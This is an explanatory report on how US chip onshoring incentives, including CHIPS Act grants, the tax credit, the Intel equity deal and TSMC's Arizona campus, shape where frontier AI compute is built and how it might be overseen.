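# How US chip onshoring incentives affect where frontier AI is built and who can oversee it

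## What does it take to build frontier AI, and where is it done?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Developers train and run these models on specialised chips, and most of the best chips are made in Taiwan. The United States has been trying to move some of that manufacturing to its own territory, a policy known as onshoring. The policy began with the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds domestic chip production through grants, loans and a tax credit. The government has since added equity stakes in chip companies and relief from import tariffs. The main test of the policy is the campus that TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest contract chipmaker, is building in Arizona.

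The policy matters for AI safety because many proposals for overseeing AI rely on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of electricity, and sellers can refuse to supply the chips. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that controls built into the hardware are workable only while it has few manufacturers, and that the time left to use this approach is shrinking. Many companies contribute to making an AI chip, so the effect of a new factory depends on which part of the work it takes over.

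### From design to data centre

The chip supply chain's final product is an AI accelerator, a chip package that combines processor dies with fast memory. Production starts with a design, usually an American one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), credits Nvidia of California with over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. Together with AMD and China's Huawei, these firms account for the large majority of the total, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence* and drawing on analysts' estimates, puts Nvidia's share higher, at 86 per cent of accelerators. The figures probably differ because market-share counts tend to leave out the chips that Google and Amazon build, which are largely for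 their own data centres. All of these designers depend on specialised design software, and three firms hold 74 per cent of that market.

The design then goes to a fab, a factory that builds chips up in layers on silicon wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands makes every EUV machine. Five firms account for 70 per cent of wafer-fabrication equipment, and five for 90 per cent of blank wafers.

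Chipmakers call each generation of chip manufacturing technology a process node. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N4, N3 and N2, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The numbers once referred to a physical dimension in nanometres but are now mostly just names. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. Nvidia's H100, the 2022 accelerator that analysts use as a unit of compute, has 80 billion transistors. Engineers design each chip for a particular node, so a fab that runs an older node cannot simply take over production. When a company announces an "advanced" fab, the fab's node determines which accelerators it could make.

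According to Stanford HAI, TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, with newer production in Arizona. Akimitsu writes that Taiwan has 92 per cent of the world's leading-edge fabrication of logic chips, which compute rather than store data. That figure comes from a 2021 study, which predates any output from Arizona, so it is a fair estimate of Taiwan's share when the US subsidies began but not a reliable guide to the exact share today.

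A processor die also needs data to work on, and ordinary memory cannot deliver it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster because it stacks memory chips and places the stacks right beside the processor, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it, and SK Hynix has about 57 per cent of the market. Although Micron is American, TechNews' *晶圓在美、封裝在台！「美國製造」AI 晶片的骨感現實，關鍵環節仍斷鏈* (2026), a Taiwanese trade article, reported in July that the American chip industry still relies heavily on Asia for HBM.

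It reported the same of advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory into one working accelerator. In CoWoS, TSMC's main version, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer whose fine wiring carries data between them. TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of this work, nearly all of it in Taiwan, so a processor wafer from a US fab generally has to go to Asia to become part of an accelerator.

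A shortage at any of these steps delays the others, and shortages can occur at different times. Two accelerators can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and wafer capacity, so Epoch AI tracks each input separately instead of counting finished chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The Washington think tank CNAS judged in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

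Contract manufacturers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere then mount the accelerators on boards and build them into servers. Many of these manufacturers are Taiwanese, and the best known are Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Assembly plants are far easier to move than fabs, and Akimitsu offers no concentration figure for them. Chips also cross borders inside servers, both legally and illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

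The last step takes place in a data centre, where a developer links thousands of accelerators to train one model, often for months. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, although this count does not separate giant AI sites from small ones. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large AI sites were running or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s. China had three of the top 60. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

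Electricity limits where new data centres can go more than any supplier's market share does. Akimitsu cites a typical wait of about five years for a new American power plant to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. Making chips in the US does not shorten that wait. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and are projected to use 6.7 to 12 per cent in 2028.

### How concentrated is each step?

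"Three firms hold 74 per cent" and "one firm holds 57 per cent" are hard to compare. Akimitsu puts them on one scale with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which US antitrust agencies use when they review mergers. To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. For high-bandwidth memory, the sum is:

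57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Akimitsu gives only the 57 per cent and the total, and 22 and 21 are the whole-number shares that fit. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.4. The US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

Akimitsu took his market shares from existing data. The figure for models is based on one day of data, 20 July 2026, from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Market-research firms supplied the shares for cloud computing, memory and packaging. Lithography has only one seller, so its figure is 10,000 by definition.

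| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model usage | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

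He squares only the shares of firms named in his sources and omits the small firms they group together, so each score is a minimum. The omission makes little difference for packaging, where the score would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 even if one rival held all of the remaining 10 per cent.

The model figure is the least reliable because it leaves out people who use ChatGPT in its own app rather than through OpenRouter, and Akimitsu warns that one routing platform doesn't capture all usage. The cloud figure is weaker in a different way, because it uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing power. Epoch AI looked at ownership instead and estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Five equal owners with that combined share would score about 1,000, and unequal ones more,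 so the estimate is compatible with Akimitsu's 1,410. His broad finding, that concentration rises from models back towards the machinery, would hold even if the model figure were far too low, since doubling it would still leave it at not much more than half the score for memory.

Akimitsu argues that for some inputs to AI, a monopolist's power to raise the price, which is what usually worries economists, hardly matters. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price adds about θ per cent to that cost. His main example is gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, of which China produces about 99 per cent. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add 0.1 per cent to that cost, but having no gallium would stop production. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The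 argument fits minerals best, because memory and packaging make up much more of an accelerator's cost and their buyers have to worry about price as well as supply.

Akimitsu's packaging score is calculated by firm rather than by country, so it does not change when an existing supplier moves production to the US. If TSMC moved half of its packaging to Arizona, the step would still score 8,100. If the score were calculated by country, with all of TSMC's present packaging treated as Taiwanese, the same move would cut it to about 4,050. A government can therefore reduce its dependence on Taiwan without gaining a new supplier.

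### Which countries have the compute?

In the latest estimate by country, published on 27 October 2026, Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch used customs records. Because of the bottleneck in packaging, nearly all advanced AI chips leave Taiwan as finished packages, so most of them appear in trade data. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, writes that Epoch also found that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, far more than its share of computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

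Epoch AI used a different method for an older estimate, adding up the known clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. The two methods give similar American shares, which is good reason to trust that figure. China's share is less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s was smuggled into China through 2025, and the middle value, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

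Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a lower figure for China, with Chinese companies holding just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure covers chips those companies bought, wherever the chips are located, and excludes smuggled chips, so it does not measure how much compute is running inside China.

### Four locations that people confuse

Where AI "is built" can mean where companies make the chips, where they install them, where the developer is incorporated, or where people use the model. The chips come mainly from Taiwan, with memory from South Korea, and most are installed in American data centres. The developers are mostly American or Chinese. Users can be anywhere with an internet connection.

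*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of large AI clusters, notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent their machines out remotely through the cloud. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute went to users other than the leading developers, although OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

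The developer's nationality is a separate matter. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations produced 79 and American ones 68. His country-level concentration index for developers rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 value is based on 23 models, and the 2025 counts give a value of only about 4,000. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33 per cent for American developers' models. Those percentages classify models by where the developer is based and do not show where the users are.

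Many of the machines that process such requests are American. The opinion article *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the American lead in chips and cloud services is helping Chinese developers find customers. For example, a company in Brazil could use a model from a developer in Hangzhou, running in Virginia on an accelerator packaged in Taiwan, and four governments would have some connection to the exchange.

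The US onshoring incentives aim to move chip manufacturing to the United States. Grants and tax credits pay for factories, and tariff relief rewards firms that build capacity in the country. The incentives do not target the other three locations. The United States already had most of the world's AI compute while Taiwan was making nearly all the chips. So far, according to TechNews, American wafer capacity is growing, but packaging and high-bandwidth memory remain in Asia.

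## What has the CHIPS Act produced?

Much of the public money behind that new wafer capacity comes from the CHIPS Act. President Biden signed it in August 2022, after a pandemic chip shortage had alarmed both parties. By then the US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent. Congress provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit for chip factories, and the cost of that credit depends on how much companies build.

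Four years after the CHIPS Act passed, TSMC and Intel have each brought a new Arizona fab into volume production, according to *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper. Most of the other large facilities announced since 2020 are still under construction.

### How a company gets the money

NIST, a standards agency inside the Department of Commerce, runs the grant programme. *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a July report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, describes how it works. Companies applied between February 2023 and June 2024. If officials thought an applicant reasonably likely to succeed, they signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, which named a sum but did not guarantee it. They then examined the proposal in detail (due diligence) and negotiated a final contract.

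Even after signing a final contract, a company has to build first, and the department reimburses it as it reaches agreed milestones, the last of which falls in October 2033. An award is therefore the most a company can receive, and the payments may be years away.

The contracts also bar recipients, for ten years, from certain transactions with China and other countries of concern. Recipients must pay prevailing local wages and show that state and local governments are contributing, which some applicants could not do. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025), Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen count 692 initial statements of interest and 92 full applications.

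By the end of January 2025, 19 companies had final awards worth up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, and two of them also had loans totalling $5.5 billion. Four companies hold 84 per cent of the combined sum.

| Company | Grants and loans, up to | Share of total | Main product at the funded sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | 32% | Leading-edge logic |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | 22% | Leading-edge logic |
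| Micron | $6.2 billion | 17% | Memory |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | 13% | Leading-edge logic |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | 4% | Older-node chips |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | 4% | Older-node chips |
| SK Hynix | $1.0 billion | 3% | AI memory |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | 1% | Packaging |
| Eleven others | $1.3 billion | 3% | Materials, components, specialised chips |

The grant amounts in the original contracts help to explain why packaging and high-bandwidth memory lag behind wafer production. Officials awarded about 59 per cent of the money to leading-edge logic fabs and less than 4 per cent to SK Hynix and Amkor combined, whose plants are most directly involved in the two lagging steps.

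Another 12 companies had signed preliminary terms for 18 projects but were still waiting for final awards in June 2026. Their proposed awards total only about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed, which makes power electronics. The delay has very little effect on the supply of AI chips, though it matters a good deal to those companies.

The change of government in January 2025 put the signed awards in doubt as well. In March, President Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the Act and argued that tariffs were a better way to bring factories back to the US. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in June that a federal contribution of 4 per cent or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". Only two of the 40 projects had awards worth 5 per cent or less of their value, and Samsung's award was worth 12.8 per cent.

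The Congressional Research Service has found no award that the administration has publicly cancelled or cut. TSMC's and Micron's awards fell below 4 per cent of their promised investment because the companies pledged to invest more, and Micron's award rose by $275 million in the process. A company can lower this percentage by announcing more investment, long before construction begins.

### The tax credit

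A company that builds a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment can claim the tax credit without being selected for it, whether or not it has a grant. The credit began at 25 per cent of qualifying investment. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35 per cent for property that comes into use after the end of that year, as Leddy explains in *Bipartisan Push for Semiconductor Credit Extension Expansion*. This increased the credit on $20 billion of qualifying investment from $5 billion to $7 billion. A company that owes less tax than its credit can take the difference in cash. The main limit is that construction must begin by 31 December 2026.

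For most large projects the credit is worth more than the grant. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Act's tax provisions to cost about $24 billion. Companies have since announced more than $825 billion of chip investment across 30 states, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). If only a quarter of that investment went ahead and qualified at 35 per cent, the credit would cost about $72 billion, nearly twice the manufacturing grant fund.

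### Why projects are late

The grant programme itself contributed to delays. Samsung announced a fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. The Commerce Department signed its first preliminary terms in December 2023, 16 months after the Act became law, and Samsung was still waiting for its own. That month, Samsung moved full-scale production to 2025. Trade media reported that Samsung had been pressing the government to pay out faster and suggested that the late award had contributed to the new schedule. The Congressional Research Service's account of the Taylor schedule ends with that announcement. TSMC named uncertainty about its award as one reason for postponing its second Arizona fab.

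Micron's largest delay came after it had signed a contract. In November 2025 it moved the opening of its first fab in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. Micron told local media that it based the new date on how long other fabs had taken, including TSMC's in Arizona. The county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Micron also planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands, so the project needed a federal environmental review even though Congress had exempted some subsidised chip projects from one. Work began in January 2026, and legal challenges followed.

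Intel received the largest grant of any company, but it lacked customers. In February 2025 it delayed the opening of its fab in New Albany, Ohio, from 2026 to 2030, citing the needs of its business and "broader market demand". In July it warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. In September it agreed to make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems, and in June 2026 it was still building in Ohio. Intel's case shows the limits of a construction subsidy, which makes a fab cheaper to build but does not provide buyers for its wafers.

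### Intel's grant becomes a government shareholding

In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in unpaid awards to Intel in return for 9.9 per cent of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion remained from Intel's original contract, which was worth about $7.9 billion. The other $3.2 billion was due from Secure Enclave, a separate Department of Defense programme to secure chips for national security uses. On completion, the deal would make the government Intel's largest single shareholder.

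The deal also released Intel from the project milestones in its commercial award. Under those milestones, construction delays would have delayed payment. Under the new terms, the government pays the $5.7 billion "as promptly as practicable", and Intel loses none of it if construction in Ohio is delayed further. The Secure Enclave money is still subject to its own conditions.

The government gave up its main means of influencing how fast Intel builds its factories, but it gained a safeguard against their sale. If Intel's share of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent, the government may buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage such a sale. Intel has warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could still void the deal.

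The Commerce Department has not taken equity in every company it funds under the CHIPS Act. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. But in January 2026 the department offered USA Rare Earth, a minerals company, $277 million in CHIPS Act funds and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for equity.

### What the employment studies measured

Detailed data on chip supply appear slowly, so the first economic studies of the Act measured jobs, which US agencies count every quarter. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in places that a policy affects and subtracts the change over the same period in similar places that it does not:

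effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose counties with fabs gained 200 chip jobs each while comparison counties gained 20. The method would estimate that the policy added 180 jobs per county. This assumes both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy.

Erten and colleagues compared counties in two ways, using data from 2015 to early 2025. They first compared counties that already had semiconductor facilities with counties that had other high-tech employers but no chip production. They also compared counties that had fabs with counties that had only other semiconductor facilities, such as design offices.

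| | Chip counties against other high-tech counties | Fab counties against chip counties without fabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Extra semiconductor jobs per county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Semiconductor jobs, all affected counties | about 16,400 | about 14,900 |

The last row multiplies the jobs per county by the number of counties, which gives roughly 15,000 to 16,000 direct jobs nationally. This total leaves out any effect the Act had on both groups of counties alike, because subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it. The paper argues that such effects were probably small. Its results for total county employment and output were mixed.

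Before the Act, the chip industry's main trade association forecast 42,000 new jobs in the industry. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the credit, gives a figure of 68,000 facility jobs for the projects companies have announced since. The forecasts describe finished projects and the study covers the first few years, so the gap between them does not yet prove the forecasts wrong.

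Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and where TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion through the 2030s. For each industry, they took the 40 counties closest to Maricopa in size, leaving out neighbouring counties and any that had attracted more than $10 billion of chip investment. They weighted these counties so that their combined employment tracked Maricopa's before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. They then estimated the investment's effect as the difference between employment in Maricopa and in the weighted counties after that date.

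Construction employment grew most. Firms that put up non-residential buildings employed 33 per cent more people than the comparison predicted, and contractors that install wiring, plumbing and similar systems employed 13 per cent more. Together, these gains averaged about 9,700 jobs from 2021 to 2025 and were 14,900 in 2025. Industries that supply the fabs added about 7,100 jobs on average and 11,600 in 2025. The supplier figures are much less certain because the more conservative of two statistical tests found a clear effect in only one of eight supplier industries.

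In chip manufacturing itself, they found no net gain in jobs, with 2025 employment about 1,300 below the comparison. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel was cutting staff in the same county. Fabs also need few workers for their cost. The industry's annual capital spending is about $100,000 per employee, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole.

This result and the national study's can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Wu and Liu compared Maricopa's chip employment with that of other counties that had at least 100 chip jobs, the kind of counties where Erten and colleagues found gains. Chip counties in general may have added workers, with Maricopa adding no more than the rest.

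More than 80 per cent of the supplier jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services. Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan rose relative to those of other states after 2021. This is probably because TSMC's suppliers opened sales and support offices in Arizona but kept manufacturing in Taiwan. Specialised suppliers move production only when local demand covers the cost of a new plant. Several have announced plants near Phoenix, but these were still at an early stage at the end of 2025. Until such plants open, an American fab depends on shipments from Taiwan, even though it is meant to reduce the risks of relying on the island.

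Wu and Liu also put a price on the jobs:

$14.5 billion in grants ÷ 26,500 jobs in 2025 = about $550,000 per job

Including tax credits, the cost per job is close to $1 million, compared with $22,000 to $125,000 in earlier studies of fiscal stimulus. This rough estimate may be too high because the $14.5 billion award total appears to include all of Intel's award, part of which was for Oregon and Ohio, and because the tax calculation applies the 35 per cent rate to fabs that began production before that rate took effect. It may also be too low, because the tax calculation uses the $32 billion that the companies announced for their first fabs in 2020 and 2021, and they may have spent more since. Even half the estimated cost would be well above the range for ordinary stimulus. However, Congress's main aim was a secure supply of chips, and a highly automated fab could serve that aim while employing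 very few people.

### How much would companies have built anyway?

Neither study settles how much of the new capacity exists because of the subsidies, a question economists call additionality. A subsidy is additional if it leads a company to build something it would otherwise have built later, abroad or not at all. If the company would have gone ahead with the same plans anyway, the subsidy is a windfall.

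The best evidence that government support changed behaviour comes from before the Act existed. In May 2021 Senator Chuck Schumer filed a forerunner of the Act, and the next day shares in chipmakers with American factories rose by more than the wider market would explain. US chip employment began rising sharply at about the same time. That July GlobalFoundries announced a second fab in Malta, New York, and the following January local media reported that the company was waiting for the law to pass before filing construction plans.

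The chip shortage could also explain the hiring, since companies short of capacity would have hired without the Act. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, five or six months before the hiring began, and that Canada's chip industry saw no similar jump. The share prices support them. The delay and the Canadian comparison are weaker evidence, because a manufacturer can easily take half a year to decide on an expansion and recruit for it, and Canada's chip industry is small. The study's method can separate the Act's effect from those of other big spending laws of the period, which affected all kinds of counties, but not from a shock specific to chipmaking, which would also show up in the chip counties.

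National employment also stopped rising at about the time the Act was signed. It stayed level until mid-2024, then fell sharply just before the first large awards. The hiring of 2021 and 2022 came before those awards, so grant money already received could not have caused it.

TSMC's first Arizona fab is hard to credit to the Act because the company announced it in May 2020 and broke ground in April 2021, 16 months before the Act became law. TSMC may have expected help by the time it broke ground, since federal officials had been courting chipmakers directly and senators had introduced a $52 billion chip bill in June 2020. Public documents would contain little evidence of such an expectation.

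AI demand has since become a strong reason to build fabs. Global chip sales in March 2026 were 79 per cent higher by value than a year earlier. TSMC reportedly brought forward mass production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed the change to demand from AI customers. Intel, which has a larger grant but fewer customers, delayed its Ohio project by four years. For these two companies, orders seem to explain the pace of construction better than grants do.

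High demand does not explain why TSMC builds in Arizona, however, because it could meet the same orders from new fabs in Taiwan, where construction is faster. Subsidies and tariffs therefore probably affect where new leading-edge capacity is built more than how much is built. The effect of the subsidies is hard to separate from that of tariff threats, because TSMC and Micron enlarged their American plans in 2025 while the president was promising duties on imported chips. 박 reports that Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argued in November 2026 that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and the tax credit makes the investment affordable.

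A grant worth less than 4 per cent of a project is unlikely to decide where it goes when the same project may qualify for a 35 per cent credit. The credit, along with tariffs, is therefore the more plausible influence on TSMC's later fabs. The grants mattered more to smaller firms. The 12 companies still waiting for their money could provide a partial test of whether the grants were needed, since any that built on schedule without the money evidently did not need it. Most of them make specialised or older chips, so the test would provide little evidence about AI accelerators.

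The 2025 increase in the tax credit is the clearest case of a likely windfall. When the Senate was considering a rise to 30 per cent, Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* pointed out that the deadline for starting construction would not move. Congress eventually raised the credit to 35 per cent and kept the deadline. A company already halfway through building a fab received 10 percentage points more for a decision it had made years before. The higher rate could still have saved a project at risk of cancellation, or persuaded a company to start construction in 2026 instead of 2027. A later deadline would have done more for projects that companies had not yet planned.

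### What ends in December 2026

Fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, was the last for which the Act provides new money for manufacturing grants, although companies with contracts can still collect payments as they meet their milestones. Research funding continues, but none of the recent awards described here pays for a fab that makes AI chips. In July, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent worth $874 million with GlobalFoundries, Kepler and other companies (Jamison, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, 2026). Final research awards of up to $389 million to four firms followed in October, for work on power semiconductors and their materials (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). The most recent award gives up to $38 million to Diraq, which develops quantum computing hardware (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces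 Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

Congress had not extended the tax credit by 27 November 2026. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states have Samsung's and TSMC's main American sites respectively, introduced a bill to extend it for five years. Gelsinger wants one year more. A 2025 bill, the *Building Advanced Semiconductors Investment Credit Act*, proposed raising the rate to 35 per cent and moving the deadline to the end of 2030, but Congress has so far enacted only the higher rate.

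Extending the tax credit has senior support in both parties. In August, the Republican chairman and the leading Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee promised to work for it in *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, brought company executives to Congress in July to lobby for the extension. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes it, arguing that letting the credit expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out. Any subsidy to data centres is indirect, since chipmakers claim the credit and data-centre owners benefit only if it makes chips cheaper or more plentiful.

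On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a year-end package that would combine short-term government funding with other bills (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The package could include the chip credit, but Thune named the annual defence bill and the farm bill as candidates and did not mention the credit. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and the Cornyn–Kelly bill lapses if it has not passed when the new Congress takes office on 3 January. The next Congress could revive the credit and backdate it, but a company choosing a site this winter cannot count on that.

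## What can TSMC make in Arizona, and what still has to go abroad?

TSMC holds the largest package of CHIPS Act grants and loans. Its first plan for Phoenix, announced in May 2020, was much smaller than the present one. It called for a single $12 billion fab that would process 20,000 wafers a month on TSMC's N5 node from 2024. That fab now makes processors for Apple and Nvidia in volume. The campus cannot yet turn Nvidia's processors into finished AI accelerators, because they still need packaging and memory from Asia.

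### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC has raised its planned investment four times.

| Date | Planned total | What TSMC added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | A third fab |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four or more further plants |

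The July increase followed a trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan, and NIST presents it as a result of that agreement. TSMC attributed the increase to demand from American customers.

Most of the $265 billion has no timetable. Analysts asked for one twice during TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). C.C. Wei, the chairman, replied that the company had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and customer demand. TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, so the Arizona total equals more than four years of spending at that rate.

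The number of fabs is also unsettled. The Commerce Department counts 12 facilities: six fabs and two packaging plants from the March 2025 plan, and four new ones. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes all four as fabs for 2-nanometre or newer processes, which would bring the total to ten fabs and two packaging plants. But when an analyst asked Wei whether his "four or more" included packaging plants, he said yes, so the campus could have fewer than ten fabs and more than two packaging plants.

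On 4 December 2026 President Trump gave a figure of $365 billion. He was at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, where Wei had just said that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion. Trump added this to the existing $265 billion. As Coglianese (2026), in *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, reports, the company then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July, which the total already included:

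$65 billion + $100 billion (March 2025) + $100 billion (July 2026) = $265 billion

A White House official nevertheless stood by the $365 billion figure, and a White House release repeated it the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC's figure is better because the money is TSMC's and no one has identified a second $100 billion of projects.

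TSMC may also build elsewhere in the United States. In October Wei confirmed that a team was assessing sites in Texas, and that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk (Chinese transcript in 张雅琦, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Wei said TSMC would have to run any such plant itself.

### One working fab

Only the first of the Arizona fabs makes chips for sale.

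| Fab | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | N4 | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building finished, equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth | Not specified | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |
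| Sixth and later | 2-nanometre generation or newer | Planned | No date |

N4 is an improved version of N5. After N2, TSMC names its processes in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A16 follows N2 and A14 follows A16. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that TSMC lists A14 among the processes it eventually expects to run in Phoenix, without saying when.

TSMC finished the building for its second fab in 2025 but expects volume production to start about two years later. In between, it has to install hundreds of machines and connect them to supplies of power, gases and very pure water. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, put the start of equipment installation in the fourth quarter of 2026.

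Engineers then adjust each machine until it gives the same results as its counterpart in Taiwan, and run test wafers through the whole line. A wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over several months, so engineers may wait weeks to learn whether a correction has worked. Customers also have to test their own designs on the new line before they accept chips from it. After that, TSMC raises output gradually as more machines come into use and fewer chips fail.

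Much of this work aims to improve yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random, so that a chip works only if none lands on it:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

A new production line can be good enough for phone chips well before it is good enough for large AI chips, because larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If a line leaves 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90 per cent of 1 cm² phone processors would have no defects, compared with about 45 per cent of 8 cm² AI processors. Designers can recover some of this loss, since many damaged AI processors still work with the faulty parts switched off.

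The first fab took about two years to go from receiving equipment to volume production. In December 2022 TSMC held a ceremony to mark the arrival of the fab's first machines, from suppliers including ASML and Applied Materials. It planned to start production in 2024, but in July 2023 it delayed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. In the end, production started in the last quarter of 2024.

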